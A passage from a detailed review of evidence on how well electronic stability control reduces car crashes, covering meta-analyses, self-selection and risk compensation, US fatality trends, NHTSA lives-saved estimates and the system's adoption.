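The reductions are largest for rollovers and for side impacts with fixed objects, the crashes most likely to follow a skid.

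The estimated effect also depends on which rollovers are counted. *Has Electronic Stability Control Reduced Rollover Crashes?* (Riexinger, Sherony and Gabler, 2019) classified a US sample of rollovers from 2006 to 2015 by what happened before each one. It estimated that ESC reduced all rollovers by 13.3%, but rollovers due to loss of control by 50.6%. Loss of control was a factor in 29.7% of the rollovers. Preventing half of those would reduce the total by about 15%, so the two estimates are consistent. When vehicles with ESC still lost control and rolled over, the most common reason was driving too fast for the conditions.

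The 50.6% is harder to reconcile with some of NHTSA's estimates. If ESC prevents only half of the rollovers that involve a loss of control, it can't prevent 67% of first-event rollovers, even if every one of them began with a skid. Chance may explain some of the gap. The improvements in stability that Sivinski suspected could also have made his estimate too high. If Riexinger and colleagues misclassified some rollovers, their estimate could be too low because it included crashes that ESC could not have prevented. Webb's 47.7% is close to their figure, but her interval is wide enough to include 67%.

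## Pooled results, driver selection and driver behaviour

By 2007 reviewers had enough studies of ESC to compare and combine them. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of a bias that all the studies share.

### The early reviews

*The effectiveness of electronic stability control in reducing real-world crashes* (Ferguson, 2007) summarised results from Japan, Europe and the United States. Fatal single-vehicle crashes fell by about 30–50% for cars and 50–70% for sport utility vehicles, and fatal rollovers fell by 70–90% for both. Fatal multi-vehicle crashes fell by 17–38%, although multi-vehicle crashes of all severities hardly changed. Ferguson called the benefits "extraordinary" and urged faster adoption. Bosch supported the review. The rollover range looks too high, since Kahane later estimated reductions of 59.5% for cars and 74% for LTVs.

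Erke published a meta-analysis in 2008. A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies statistically, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. According to SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, Erke used eight studies. Single-vehicle crashes fell by 49% (42 to 55), head-on collisions by 13% (8 to 17) and fatal multi-vehicle crashes by 32% (20 to 43).

Erke doubted the 49% figure because the data showed signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. The figure was also higher than expected from studies of how many crashes ESC could influence at all.

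Høye (2011), in *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on crashes*, updated the analysis with 12 studies and lowered the estimated reduction in single-vehicle crashes to 25%. Run-off-road crashes fell by 40% and rollovers by 50%, while multi-vehicle crashes stayed about the same overall. Høye thought even these figures were somewhat too high, especially for non-fatal crashes, and concluded that people whose cars had ESC were probably safer drivers than others.

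### The 2024 meta-analysis

The most critical review came from af Wåhlberg and Dorn, of Cranfield University in England, in 2024. They gathered 23 studies and divided them by place and vehicle type into 57 samples, which gave 172 estimates. The studies defined crashes in so many ways that no crash type had more than 22 estimates. The table shows the seven crash types with at least eight estimates that could be weighted.

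| Type of crash | Estimates | Pooled odds ratio (95% interval) | Reduction | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollovers | 20 | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.40) | 70% | 84% |
| Run-off-road crashes | 14 | 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49) | 60% | 87% |
| Severe injury crashes | 10 | 0.47 (0.39 to 0.57) | 53% | 0% |
| Fatal single-vehicle crashes | 8 | 0.56 (0.49 to 0.64) | 44% | 66% |
| All injury crashes | 11 | 0.68 (0.62 to 0.76) | 32% | 57% |
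| All police-reported crashes | 16 | 0.82 (0.78 to 0.86) | 18% | 61% |
| Multi-vehicle crashes | 20 | 0.87 (0.83 to 0.92) | 13% | 73% |

The 18% reduction is for a category called "all police-reported crashes" which, despite its name, leaves out control crashes. When Dang included them, the reduction was 8% for cars and 10% for LTVs.

af Wåhlberg and Dorn describe their averages as similar to those of earlier reviews. But their reductions for rollovers and run-off-road crashes are 20 percentage points larger than Høye's, which is surprising in a paper arguing that the effect of ESC is smaller than people believe. Their argument does not depend on the averages, though. They think the studies behind them are biased and too different from one another to combine.

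The last column of the table measures these differences. Results are heterogeneous when they vary more than chance can explain. To test for this, researchers take the distance between each estimate and the average, square it, divide it by the variance of that estimate, and add up the results. If only chance were at work, the total, called *Q*, would be close to the number of estimates minus one. For rollovers that would be 19, but *Q* was 121.9. I² is the share of *Q* above the expected value:

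I² = (121.9 − 19) / 121.9 = 84%

About 84% of the variation between the rollover estimates therefore reflects real differences in vehicles, roads, drivers or research methods.

This makes 70% a poor guide to what ESC would do in any particular group of vehicles. But all 22 rollover estimates that af Wåhlberg and Dorn collected were reductions, ranging from 13% to 100%, so the variation casts little doubt on whether ESC works.

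Pooling cars with LTVs explains some of the heterogeneity. All 14 run-off-road estimates come from Dang's 2007 study, which gave one figure for each vehicle type in each of seven states. The reductions were 28–66% for cars and 63–81% for LTVs, so combining them was bound to produce a high I².

Egger's test for publication bias checks whether smaller studies report larger effects, as they would if small studies with weak results went unpublished. The test was positive for run-off-road crashes, but missing studies can't be the reason, because Dang published the results for every state she analysed. Her LTV samples were smaller than her car samples and showed larger effects, which is enough to produce this pattern. The test was also positive for all injury crashes, where publication bias remains possible, but not for rollovers or fatal single-vehicle crashes.

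Results also vary when researchers agree on a method in advance. Keall, Thomas and colleagues coordinated an analysis of police data from six countries and found that single-vehicle injury crashes fell by 21% to 54%, depending on the speed zone and the condition of the road. When af Wåhlberg and Dorn averaged this project's results by country, they got reductions from 14% in Finland to 54% in Sweden. Roads, weather, drivers and errors in the data may all contribute to that gap. In the Italian sample, 74% of the cars had ESC, which af Wåhlberg and Dorn found implausible for 2008.

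### Do careful drivers explain the benefit?

af Wåhlberg and Dorn argue that self-selection by careful drivers inflates the measured benefit most when ESC is rare, and less as it becomes common. They therefore predicted that later studies would find smaller effects.

The estimated reduction shrank by 0.45 percentage points for each later year of data in one analysis, but the trend was not significant in another. af Wåhlberg and Dorn call the support for their prediction very weak. The test was also weak, because most of the data came from within a few years of 2002, when few cars had ESC. A reviewer of the paper suggested the opposite trend, since the first buyers of ESC may have wanted a luxury brand and cared little about safety features.

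Af Wåhlberg and Dorn's comparison of matched and unmatched studies is more informative. Matched studies compared versions of the same or a similar model with and without ESC, while unmatched studies compared all cars with ESC to all cars without it. Self-selection should be stronger in the unmatched studies, as they acknowledge, yet the reductions were about 14 percentage points larger in the matched ones. If careful buyers were the main reason for the apparent benefit, we would expect larger reductions in the unmatched studies.

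af Wåhlberg and Dorn had predicted larger effects in matched studies, but for a different reason. They argued that similar cars have less random variation, which makes effects stronger. This is true of measures that divide a difference by the spread of the data, but a percentage reduction in crashes isn't one of them. A more likely reason is that unmatched studies can misrecord which cars have ESC, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. A German study by Kreiss and colleagues found substantially larger effects after correcting for such errors.

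Two unmatched studies do suggest strong self-selection. For Denmark, af Wåhlberg and Dorn used the unadjusted 60% reduction in single-vehicle injury crashes, which they considered an anomaly caused by an unknown difference in method. *Effectiveness of electronic stability control on single-vehicle accidents* offers an explanation, since the reduction fell to 31% after adjustment for the driver, the car and the road. Because af Wåhlberg and Dorn used the unadjusted figure, they missed some of the best evidence for their argument.

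The other study is from Finland, where Koisaari and colleagues (2019) calculated crashes per kilometre driven, counting only drivers who were at fault. Cars with ESC had 62% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes, but also 42% fewer multi-vehicle ones. ESC is unlikely to prevent close to 42% of multi-vehicle crashes, so much of the difference probably comes from safer drivers or newer cars.

Studies of models in which ESC became standard, such as Dang's, avoid part of this bias because every buyer of the new version got ESC. A careful driver might still choose such a model over a rival for its ESC, but only people who know about ESC can do that.

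Researchers in Canada telephoned 1,017 people who drove cars with ESC from model years 2006 to 2008. Only 63% knew that their car had ESC, and 23% had never heard of it. Canadian Auto Dealer's *Canadian consumers ill-informed about vehicle safety systems* (2012) describes a later poll of 2,506 drivers by the Traffic Injury Research Foundation. Those drivers named safety, price, reliability and fuel efficiency as major considerations in choosing a car, but fewer than a third said they were familiar with features such as ESC, which was already compulsory on new cars.

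Swedish drivers were better informed. *Car drivers perceptions of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) and Anti-lock Braking Systems* (Vadeby, 2009) reports that 90% of surveyed drivers whose cars had ESC knew they had it. Ignorance of ESC limits self-selection but does not rule it out, because drivers who know nothing about ESC may still choose a brand with a reputation for safety, and such brands may have fitted it early.

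Suppose, for illustration, that ESC prevents 40% of single-vehicle crashes, and that one in five buyers of the new version chose it because of ESC. If those buyers have half the usual crash risk, the average risk among all buyers is 10% lower, and a study comparing crash rates would find a 46% reduction. If ESC had no effect, four in five buyers would have to be this careful to produce a 40% reduction.

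### Do drivers take more risks with ESC?

af Wåhlberg and Dorn also suggest that drivers who feel protected may become careless and cause more crashes of other types, including control crashes, which would make ESC look better than it is. They add that drivers may take longer to change their habits than most studies last.

To test this, they checked whether studies covering more years found smaller effects. The difference was only 0.1 percentage points per extra year and was not significant. But the length of a study is a poor measure of how long each driver has had ESC, and they point out that no ESC study has taken this time into account. They also could not separate adaptation from self-selection, because both predict that effects will decline over time.

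Surveys offer more direct evidence. In autumn 2008 Vadeby's team sent questionnaires to the drivers of 1,000 Swedish cars with ESC and 1,000 without it, and 48% replied. One question described a badly rutted rural road with large puddles, in pouring rain, where the limit was 90 km/h. Drivers rated how likely they were to drive at 90 km/h, first imagining that their car had ESC and then that it did not.

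In *Car drivers' perceptions of electronic stability control (ESC) systems*, Vadeby, Wiklund and Forward (2011) reported that drivers said they were more likely to take a risk with ESC than without it. Men were more willing than women to do so, and drivers aged 18–29 were the most willing age group. The researchers concluded that such behaviour could reduce the benefit of ESC.

However, the survey measured only intentions, not how these people actually drove. Each driver answered the same question about driving with and without ESC, which makes the contrast obvious and may have encouraged different answers. Vadeby also suggested that the answers might partly reflect how people thought they were supposed to use the system.

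In the Canadian survey, 90% of the owners who knew they had ESC believed it made driving safer, and 23% had noticed lasting changes in their driving since they got the car. The 23% make up about 14% of all the owners surveyed, and some of them may have become more careful. The researchers thought some drivers would probably adapt, but that the benefits of ESC probably outweighed any increase in unsafe driving. Høye reached a similar conclusion from the crash studies, and suggested adaptation might be limited because drivers knew so little about ESC.

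If so, adaptation could grow as people learn about the system. Crash comparisons would miss part of it, because more than 35% of the drivers without ESC in the Swedish survey wrongly believed that they had it. Suppose believing they have ESC makes drivers 10% more likely to crash. Crashes would rise by about 9% among Swedish drivers with ESC, 90% of whom knew they had it, and by at least 3.5% among those without it, because the mistaken drivers would take the extra risk without ESC's protection. A comparison of the two groups would show an increase of only about 5%.

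### Control crashes and target crashes

Another objection concerns the choice of control crashes. Many studies used rear-end collisions, but some counted only the car that was struck, some counted both cars, and others did not say which. This matters because drivers who feel safe may follow too closely and hit the car in front. Høye thought rear-end collisions might increase with ESC. Other studies relied on police judgements of fault, which are subjective, although af Wåhlberg and Dorn note that errors in these judgements usually make an effect look smaller.

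Studies that used rear-end collisions as the control found reductions 8 percentage points smaller than other studies did, though the difference was not significant. They should have found larger reductions if extra rear-end collisions were inflating the results. Induced exposure as a whole did not seem to exaggerate the effect either, but only three of the 57 samples used another method. One of those three, Keall and Newstead (2021), is useful because it covers crashes in Australia and New Zealand from 2008 to 2017, when far more cars had ESC. It found 64% fewer rollovers per registered vehicle with ESC and 9% fewer crashes of all kinds.

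af Wåhlberg and Dorn are right that a narrow choice of target crashes can make a modest benefit look impressive. In a Canadian study by Chouinard and Lécuyer (2011), ESC prevented 41% of the crashes that it was likely to affect. These made up 24% of all crashes, so the total fell by only about 10%.

To test whether narrow definitions had raised the estimates, af Wåhlberg and Dorn looked at the share of each sample's crashes that were target crashes. For rollovers, samples with a smaller share tended to show larger reductions, with a correlation of 0.69. The correlations for three other types of crash pointed the same way but were not significant. However, where ESC prevents more rollovers, fewer remain in the sample, so some correlation would appear even if every study used the same definition.

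The estimated effect of ESC on rollovers depends on which rollovers are counted. Riexinger and colleagues found that ESC had almost no effect on rollovers without a loss of control, as we would expect from a system that corrects skids. af Wåhlberg and Dorn thought this peculiar, and they excluded the study's 13% reduction in all rollovers as an outlier. Fourteen of the 22 rollover estimates they collected were Dang's, and she counted only first-event rollovers. The pooled 70% reduction is therefore probably too high for rollovers in general.

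They suggested converting every result into a reduction in all crashes to make the studies easier to compare, but left this for future work. In most of the studies that already report this figure, it is between 2% and 10%.

### The same crashes counted more than once

Several teams analysed the same American crashes, and a Swedish team published successive versions of one study, so counting each paper separately would overstate the amount of evidence. af Wåhlberg and Dorn found that Høye included both Farmer's 2006 study and Dang's 2007 study, which overlap heavily. Høye also attributed 18 estimates of ESC's effect to another paper, but af Wåhlberg and Dorn found no such estimates in the source Høye cited.

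Double counting makes confidence intervals too narrow, but it biases the average only if the repeated studies are unusual. af Wåhlberg and Dorn tried to remove the overlaps but did not remove them all. Their fatal single-vehicle estimates include both Green and Woodrooffe's, from FARS data for 1995 to 2003, and Kahane's, from FARS data for 1994 to 2011, so some crashes probably count twice.

They call their interpretation speculative, and say that information missing from the original studies kept them from properly testing most of their hypotheses. As of December 2026, no ESC researcher appears to have published a reply.

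### What random assignment would add

af Wåhlberg and Dorn recommend studying company fleets, ideally with random assignment. An employer could give some drivers cars with ESC and others the same cars without it, by lot, much as the Munich researchers did with ABS in taxis. Careful drivers could not choose ESC, and the company would know how far each car had travelled. If the study lasted several years, it would include any change in driving habits.

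A fleet study without random assignment would solve only part of the problem. Drivers would not choose their own cars, but companies that care about safety might be more likely both to buy ESC and to train their drivers better.

The main difficulty is that the experiment would have to be large. If 10 in every 10,000 cars without ESC had a single-vehicle crash each year, and ESC reduced this to 6, an experiment would need about 78,000 car-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with 10,000 cars, half of them with ESC, would have to run it for about 16 years. Fatal crashes are far rarer, so no single fleet could measure the effect on deaths. A company also couldn't buy new cars without ESC for comparison in countries that now require it.

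af Wåhlberg and Dorn go further and say that comparisons without experimental control will never be adequate while only some cars have a technology. This is too strict for the largest effects. Differences between buyers could hardly account for the whole 74% reduction in fatal LTV rollovers that Kahane found, though they could explain the 13% reduction in multi-vehicle crashes.

Once most cars have ESC, researchers can also check whether the crashes it should prevent have become less common nationwide. *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2023) did this for the United States and found much smaller effects.

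## National crash trends as the system spread

National crash totals include all drivers, so self-selection can't distort them. If ESC prevents a large share of certain crashes, those crashes should become rarer nationwide as ESC spreads.

### The size of the expected fall

If vehicles with and without ESC would otherwise crash equally often, the expected fall in fatal single-vehicle crashes is the share of vehicles with ESC multiplied by its effectiveness. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) reports that 46.5% of registered US passenger vehicles in 2014 were built with ESC. Kahane estimated that ESC reduced these crashes by 38% for cars and 56% for LTVs, so 45% is a reasonable figure for the whole fleet. Multiplying 46.5% by 45% gives an expected fall of about 21%.

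The 46.5% is probably for 2015. It is based on a count of 118 million vehicles, and the agency's production figures add up to that only if they include model year 2015. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2010–2014* (2016) counted 99 million vehicles for 2014, or 38.8%, which gives an expected fall of 17%. Both counts include scrapped vehicles and omit those built with ESC before model year 2006. Still, by the mid-2010s fatal single-vehicle crashes should have been roughly a fifth less common than without ESC.

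That fall would have been gradual, because in the 2016 figures the share of vehicles with ESC grew by 3 to 7 percentage points a year, enough to lower fatal single-vehicle crashes by only 1% to 3% annually. Cars also stay on the road for a long time. According to IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* (2016), the Highway Loss Data Institute predicted that the share of registered vehicles with standard or optional ESC would not reach 95% until 2032.

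### What happened to the totals

The table shows deaths among occupants of US passenger vehicles, from IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Passenger vehicle occupants* (2026). The last column gives the number of deaths in single-vehicle crashes for every 100 deaths in multi-vehicle crashes.

| Year | Single-vehicle, with rollover | Single-vehicle, no rollover | Multi-vehicle | Single per 100 multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
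| 1991 | 7,744 | 7,130 | 15,902 | 94 |
| 1997 | 7,744 | 6,763 | 17,941 | 81 |
| 2006 | 8,770 | 6,585 | 15,331 | 100 |
| 2012 | 6,199 | 5,091 | 10,489 | 108 |
| 2014 | 5,498 | 4,957 | 10,595 | 99 |
| 2015 | 5,723 | 5,033 | 11,883 | 91 |
| 2021 | 5,558 | 5,803 | 15,104 | 75 |
| 2024 | 4,547 | 5,138 | 13,028 | 74 |

From 2006 to 2014, deaths in single-vehicle crashes fell by 32%, more than ESC alone should have achieved. Deaths in multi-vehicle crashes, where ESC does much less, fell by 31%. From 2006 to 2015, the falls were 30% and 22%. The gap widened because multi-vehicle deaths rose by 12% in 2015, for reasons that had little to do with skidding, so it is not a sign that ESC began to work that year.

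The recession had an even larger effect. Total US road deaths fell by 18% between 2007 and 2009. The share of vehicles with ESC rose by 6 percentage points in those two years, which would have reduced single-vehicle deaths by less than 3%. People drive less in a recession and buy fewer new cars, which slows the spread of ESC. Dividing deaths by distance driven corrects for the number of miles but not for the kind of trip. If people gave up mainly risky trips, such as late-night drives, the death rate per mile would fall too.

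The ratio of single-vehicle to multi-vehicle deaths was also rising before ESC could have mattered much. In 1997, when the first cars with ESC went on sale in the United States, there were 81 single-vehicle deaths for every 100 multi-vehicle deaths. By 2006 that figure had risen to 100, although few vehicles on the road had ESC. Sport utility vehicles probably explain part of this rise. They are more likely than cars to be in fatal single-vehicle crashes, and deaths among their occupants doubled over those nine years.

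Other vehicle improvements, by contrast, lower the totals. For example, NHTSA found that LTVs with a higher static stability factor had lower odds of rolling over in single-vehicle crashes, whether or not they had ESC. International comparisons are also hard to interpret. Naumann, West and colleagues report in *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths* that the road death rate rose by 22.5% in the United States between 2013 and 2022, while it fell by a median of 19.4% in 27 other high-income countries. ESC was spreading in both Europe and the United States during those years, so most of that difference must have other causes.

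### Newer vehicles and the rollovers that ESC targets

In *The Effect of ESC on Passenger Vehicle Rollover Fatality Trends*, Sivinski (2014) tried to explain why rollovers still accounted for about a third of passenger vehicle deaths. The share had barely changed between 2001 and 2012, although his earlier work for NHTSA had found that ESC prevented more than half of fatal first-event rollovers.

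He gave two main reasons. First, only about a third of rollover deaths happen in first-event rollovers, and many of the rest follow a collision that ESC could not have prevented. Second, few vehicles in fatal crashes had ESC. In 2010 it was standard on 5% of them and optional on another 7%. The average age of vehicles in fatal crashes had risen sharply since about 2007, so new technology was taking longer than usual to appear in them.

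Sivinski then looked only at vehicles no more than five years old. The last row of the table is the difference between the other two rows.

| Share of deaths in vehicles up to five years old | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| All rollovers | 38.3% | 24.6% |
| First-event rollovers | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Other rollovers | 22.6% | 19.7% |

The share of deaths in first-event rollovers fell by 69%, while the share in other rollovers fell by only 13%. This is the pattern ESC should produce, and it is evidence against side curtain airbags as the main explanation, since they protect people in both kinds of rollover.

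But ESC probably can't account for the whole fall. The average of NHTSA's installation rates for model years 2008 to 2012 suggests that about two-thirds of these cars and almost nine-tenths of these LTVs had ESC. By Kahane's estimates, that would reduce first-event rollovers by about 40% for cars and 64% for LTVs. Sivinski thought that more stable vehicles, curtain airbags and better window glazing also contributed, but he could not separate their effects.

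He also reported that deaths fell from 1,527 to 144, a 91% reduction. The note calls these deaths in "all rollovers", but the numbers only fit first-event rollovers. The percentage is also a misleading measure of ESC's effect. The shares imply that all deaths in newer vehicles fell by about 70%, from roughly 9,700 to 2,900, partly because fewer such vehicles were on the road after the recession. Most of the drop in rollover deaths would therefore have happened even if rollovers had remained the same share of all deaths.

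Among vehicles more than five years old, the rollover share increased. These vehicles accounted for three-quarters of deaths, so the increase hid the improvement in newer ones. Sivinski did not try to explain the increase, but it may be partly because the sport utility vehicles of the 1990s were reaching that age.

### The trend study

Sivinski's data end in 2012, when most vehicles still lacked ESC. af Wåhlberg and Dorn used national data on US fatal crashes from 1991 to 2021, along with the amount of driving, the share of vehicles with ESC and other control factors. They projected how crash rates should have changed if published estimates of ESC's effectiveness were right, and compared these projections with actual trends in single-vehicle crashes, rollovers and all fatal crashes.

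Crash rates were generally falling before ESC arrived, and they fell more slowly afterwards. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn detected no effect on single-vehicle crashes, and they concluded that the effect on rollovers could be at most two-thirds of earlier estimates. The result for all fatal crashes depended on the type of analysis. Some trends were consistent with a benefit from ESC, but they were much smaller than projected, and other factors, such as the number of vehicles per capita, could also explain them. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn attributed the gap between the projected and observed effects to self-selection and errors in the induced exposure method.

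Besides avoiding self-selection, national trends count any extra crashes caused by ESC encouraging people to take risks, and they include the less careful drivers who got ESC only when it became common. The trend does not show ESC halving fatal single-vehicle crashes, which is a serious problem for the claim that it does.

But ESC could have reduced crashes even if the crash rate fell more slowly after it arrived. Suppose better roads and seat belt use cut the rate by 2% a year until 2006 and then stopped helping. If ESC then cut the rate by 1.5% a year, the decline would slow even though ESC caused all of the decline after 2006. To measure ESC's effect, we need to know what would have happened without it, and the earlier trend is only a guess at that.

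The choice of years also greatly affects the result. Total US road deaths rose by 19% between 2019 and 2021, so the study ends at an unusually bad time. In the IIHS figures, the number of single-vehicle deaths per 100 multi-vehicle deaths fell by 25% from 2006 to 2021, but by only 7% from 1997 to 2021. The benefit therefore looks substantial when measured from 2006 but almost absent when measured from 1997.

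Controlling for other factors only partly solves this. The period from 1991 to 2021 has only 31 annual values for the whole country, and ESC spread smoothly through the second half of it. Anything else that changed smoothly over the same years could appear to explain the same trend. Vehicles per capita, for example, may fit the decline as well as ESC does, and a good fit alone can't show which of them caused it.

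A national trend is better at ruling out very large effects than smaller ones. Suppose 75% of driving in 2021 was in vehicles with ESC. If ESC cut a vehicle's risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by 45%, these crashes would be 34% less common, and other causes would have had to raise them by about half to hide the drop completely. If ESC cut the risk by 25%, a rise of 23% would be enough. The ratio of single-vehicle to multi-vehicle deaths rose by about that much between 1997 and 2006, so a trend could easily miss an effect of that size.

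The result for rollovers is still a reduction of about a third, because it is two-thirds of the earlier estimates, which af Wåhlberg and Dorn put at around 50%. Riexinger and colleagues also found that ESC prevents a much smaller share of all rollovers than of those that begin with a loss of control. A projection that applied the larger percentage to every rollover would be much too high, which could explain a shortfall.

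### Death rates in new vehicles

Old cars without ESC stay on the road for years, so any effect of ESC should appear sooner in death rates for new vehicles. The next table, also from IIHS, gives driver deaths in single-vehicle rollovers per million registered vehicles one to three years old.

| Year | Cars | Pickups | Sport utility vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 24 | 48 | 55 |
| 2000 | 18 | 46 | 42 |
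| 2004 | 15 | 44 | 30 |
| 2008 | 13 | 31 | 12 |
| 2012 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| 2016 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 2024 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The timing broadly matches the spread of ESC. From 2004 to 2008 the rate fell by 60% for sport utility vehicles but only 13% for cars, and light trucks and vans as a group got ESC earlier than cars. The rate for cars then halved between 2008 and 2012, as ESC became standard on them. Once every new vehicle had ESC, the long decline largely stopped. If gradual design improvements had caused the decline, it would not obviously have stopped then, though rates this low also have less room to fall.

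ESC was clearly not the only cause. The rate for sport utility vehicles had already fallen by 45% between 1996 and 2004, when few of them had ESC. If ESC prevents 74% of first-event rollovers, it also couldn't have caused the whole 90% fall from 2004 to 2012. The recession reduced other deaths as well. Still, the number of vehicles per capita can't easily explain why the rate fell earlier for sport utility vehicles than for cars.

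These figures are a partial answer to af Wåhlberg and Dorn. Like Sivinski's note, they support a substantial effect on rollovers, which is also consistent with the trend study. They provide much less evidence about single-vehicle crashes without a rollover.

### Official estimates of lives saved

NHTSA's estimates of lives saved are not a separate measurement of the national benefit. The agency first estimated that ESC saved 863 lives in 2010, then later reduced the estimate to 682. The table gives the revised 2010 estimate from the 2016 note and the estimates for later years from the 2017 note.

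| Year | Lives saved in cars | Lives saved in LTVs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 236 | 446 | 682 |
| 2011 | 329 | 567 | 896 |
| 2012 | 466 | 759 | 1,225 |
| 2013 | 551 | 829 | 1,380 |
| 2014 | 657 | 918 | 1,575 |
| 2015 | 857 | 1,091 | 1,949 |

The calculation starts with *F*, the number of people who died in single-vehicle crashes in vehicles with standard ESC, leaving out crashes that began by hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal. If *N* people would have died without ESC, and ESC prevents a share *E* of those deaths, then *F* = *N*(1 − *E*). The number saved is *N* × *E*, which equals

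*F* × *E* / (1 − *E*)

In 2015, 1,411 people died in such crashes in cars with standard ESC. NHTSA used Kahane's effectiveness estimate of 37.8%, so 1,411 × 0.378 / 0.622 gives 857 lives saved.

The formula therefore calculates lives saved on the assumption that ESC works. If ESC had no effect, the formula would still give a large number of lives saved. The number would be even larger than if ESC worked, because more people would have died in cars with ESC.

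NHTSA's estimate of the lives ESC saved in 2010 depends heavily on the effectiveness the agency assumes. NHTSA originally estimated 863 lives saved, 497 in cars and 366 in light trucks and vans (LTVs). It then lowered the assumed effectiveness for cars from 55% to 37.8% and raised it for LTVs from 50% to 55.9%. The estimate for cars fell by more than half, although the number of deaths used to calculate it hardly changed.

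NHTSA's larger model of the lives saved by all vehicle safety technologies from 1960 to 2012 also relies on the agency's published effectiveness estimates, so it can't confirm them. af Wåhlberg and Dorn complain that calculations of national benefits far outnumber the studies that have measured whether ESC works.

The 2016 note also contains an arithmetic error. Its total of more than 4,100 lives saved from 2010 to 2014, which IIHS repeated, leaves out 2014. The note's annual figures for all five years add up to 5,749.

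The estimates are more useful as a prediction of how far deaths should have fallen nationally. In 2015, 2,272 people died in vehicles with standard ESC. This was 23.2% of all deaths in the relevant crashes, so the total was about 9,800. Adding the 1,949 people ESC is estimated to have saved gives about 11,700 deaths without it, which implies a national fall of 17%. The fall would be 24% if every vehicle with optional ESC actually had it. Both figures are close to the one-fifth fall expected from the simple calculation.

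### Data that could settle the disagreement

The study estimates and the national trends conflict most over single-vehicle crashes without a rollover. Kahane found that ESC reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes other than first-event rollovers by 31% for cars and 46% for light trucks and vans. But from 2006 to 2024, deaths in single-vehicle crashes without a rollover fell by only 22%. Over the same period, deaths fell by 15% in multi-vehicle crashes and by 48% in single-vehicle rollovers.

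Part of this contrast may come from how deaths are categorized. A car that would have spun and rolled without ESC may now leave the road pointing forwards and hit a tree, which moves the death from one category to the other. With both types combined, single-vehicle deaths fell by 26% relative to multi-vehicle deaths. If ESC prevents 45% of such crashes and about 80% of vehicles had it by 2024, we would expect a fall of roughly a third. The actual fall is closer to that than to zero, but a comparison starting in 1997 would look much worse for ESC.

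Better data on how crashes begin would help most. National records could note which crashes start with a skid, so that researchers wouldn't have to rely on whether a car rolled over or hit another vehicle. Researchers would also need the distance driven by vehicles of each age and model, which odometer readings from regular inspections could provide.

Comparing countries would help separate the effect of ESC from the effects of changes that happened everywhere at once. If ESC works as well as the crash comparisons suggest, skidding crashes should have started to fall earlier in countries where it spread earlier. af Wåhlberg and Dorn called for trend studies in other countries with good crash data and a high share of cars with ESC, such as several EU members. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study.

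Researchers could also use old cars to test whether careful buyers account for most of ESC's apparent benefit. Many early cars with ESC now belong to their second or third owners, who may be younger and less careful than the people who bought them new. Researchers could compare skidding crashes among 12-year-old cars in 2024, all of which have ESC in the United States, with those among 12-year-old cars in 2012, almost none of which did. If careful buyers do account for most of the benefit, the difference should be much smaller for these cars than it was when they were new.

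## Who fitted the system, when and why

If carmakers, buyers and governments acted on the large benefit that researchers measured, adoption of ESC should have sped up after the first field studies in 2003 and 2004, most of all on the vehicles where ESC helped most. It should also have gone at a similar pace in countries where people could read the same studies.

### American fitting rates

NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2008–2010* (2012) gives the share of new vehicles built with ESC from model year 2004 onward. The table adds Dang's figure for 2003 and a combined share calculated from the production numbers in the NHTSA note. A model year usually begins in the autumn of the year before.

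| Model year | LTVs | Cars | All light vehicles | Events in the calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | – | – | 9.7% | First field studies, from Japan and Sweden |
| 2004 | 17% | 16% | 17% | First American field studies, by Dang and Farmer |
| 2005 | 22% | 14% | 18% | Congress orders a rule |
| 2006 | 34% | 20% | 27% | NHTSA proposes to require ESC |
| 2007 | 53% | 22% | 38% | NHTSA publishes the final rule |
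| 2008 | 69% | 25% | 47% | Phase-in begins in September, with model year 2009 |
| 2009 | 85% | 47% | 65% | |
| 2010 | 87% | 76% | 81% | |

The combined figure for 2006 is close to the 28.6% that NHTSA expected at the time.

The LTV column fits the claim well. In model year 2004, LTVs and cars had ESC at the same rate. That autumn, Dang reported a much larger benefit for sport utility vehicles than for cars, and by 2008 the rate was much higher for LTVs.

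But carmakers had other reasons to fit ESC to LTVs first, some of which predate the crash studies. In about 2003, when fewer than 10% of new American cars had ESC, Wolfgang Chur, the head of automotive sales at Bosch, predicted rapid growth in the United States and told Just Auto, a trade news site, that the public was becoming more aware of deaths in sport utility rollovers. NHTSA had also begun rating vehicles for rollover resistance in 2001, and it credited the ratings with persuading carmakers to build wider, more stable sport utility vehicles. This pressure to reduce rollovers gave carmakers a motive to add ESC regardless of what Dang found.

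Cost also gave manufacturers a reason to fit ESC to light trucks. ESC needs ABS, which more cars than light trucks still lacked. NHTSA estimated that ESC cost $111 for a vehicle that already had ABS and $479 for one that needed both. Because ESC was often cheaper to add to the vehicles that benefited most, the fitting rates alone can't show how much of the pattern was due to cost and how much to the expected benefit.

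The studies are also less likely to explain the increase in 2005 than the large increases in 2007 and 2008. Vehicles of model year 2005 were already on sale when Dang and Farmer published. NHTSA expected most vehicle lines to go four or five years between redesigns, but a carmaker can make an option standard faster than that, so the studies may well have influenced the later increases.

Cars fit the claim less well. A 35% reduction in single-vehicle crashes is a large benefit by the standards of car safety, yet four model years after Dang reported it, only 25% of new cars had ESC. The share then rose to 76% in two years, as the legal phase-in began. For cars, the requirement seems to have increased adoption far more than the studies did directly.

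### Fitting before the field studies

Some carmakers made ESC standard without waiting for crash data. Mercedes-Benz had done so on all its American models by 2000, and BMW by 2001.

Around the time of those studies, more than half of new cars built in Germany had ESC, according to Chur, compared with 20% of those built in France. Bosch made three million units in 2002 and planned 3.6 million for 2003. Chur, who was selling the system, also said it could save more lives than the airbag, but nobody had yet published a crash study that could support the comparison.

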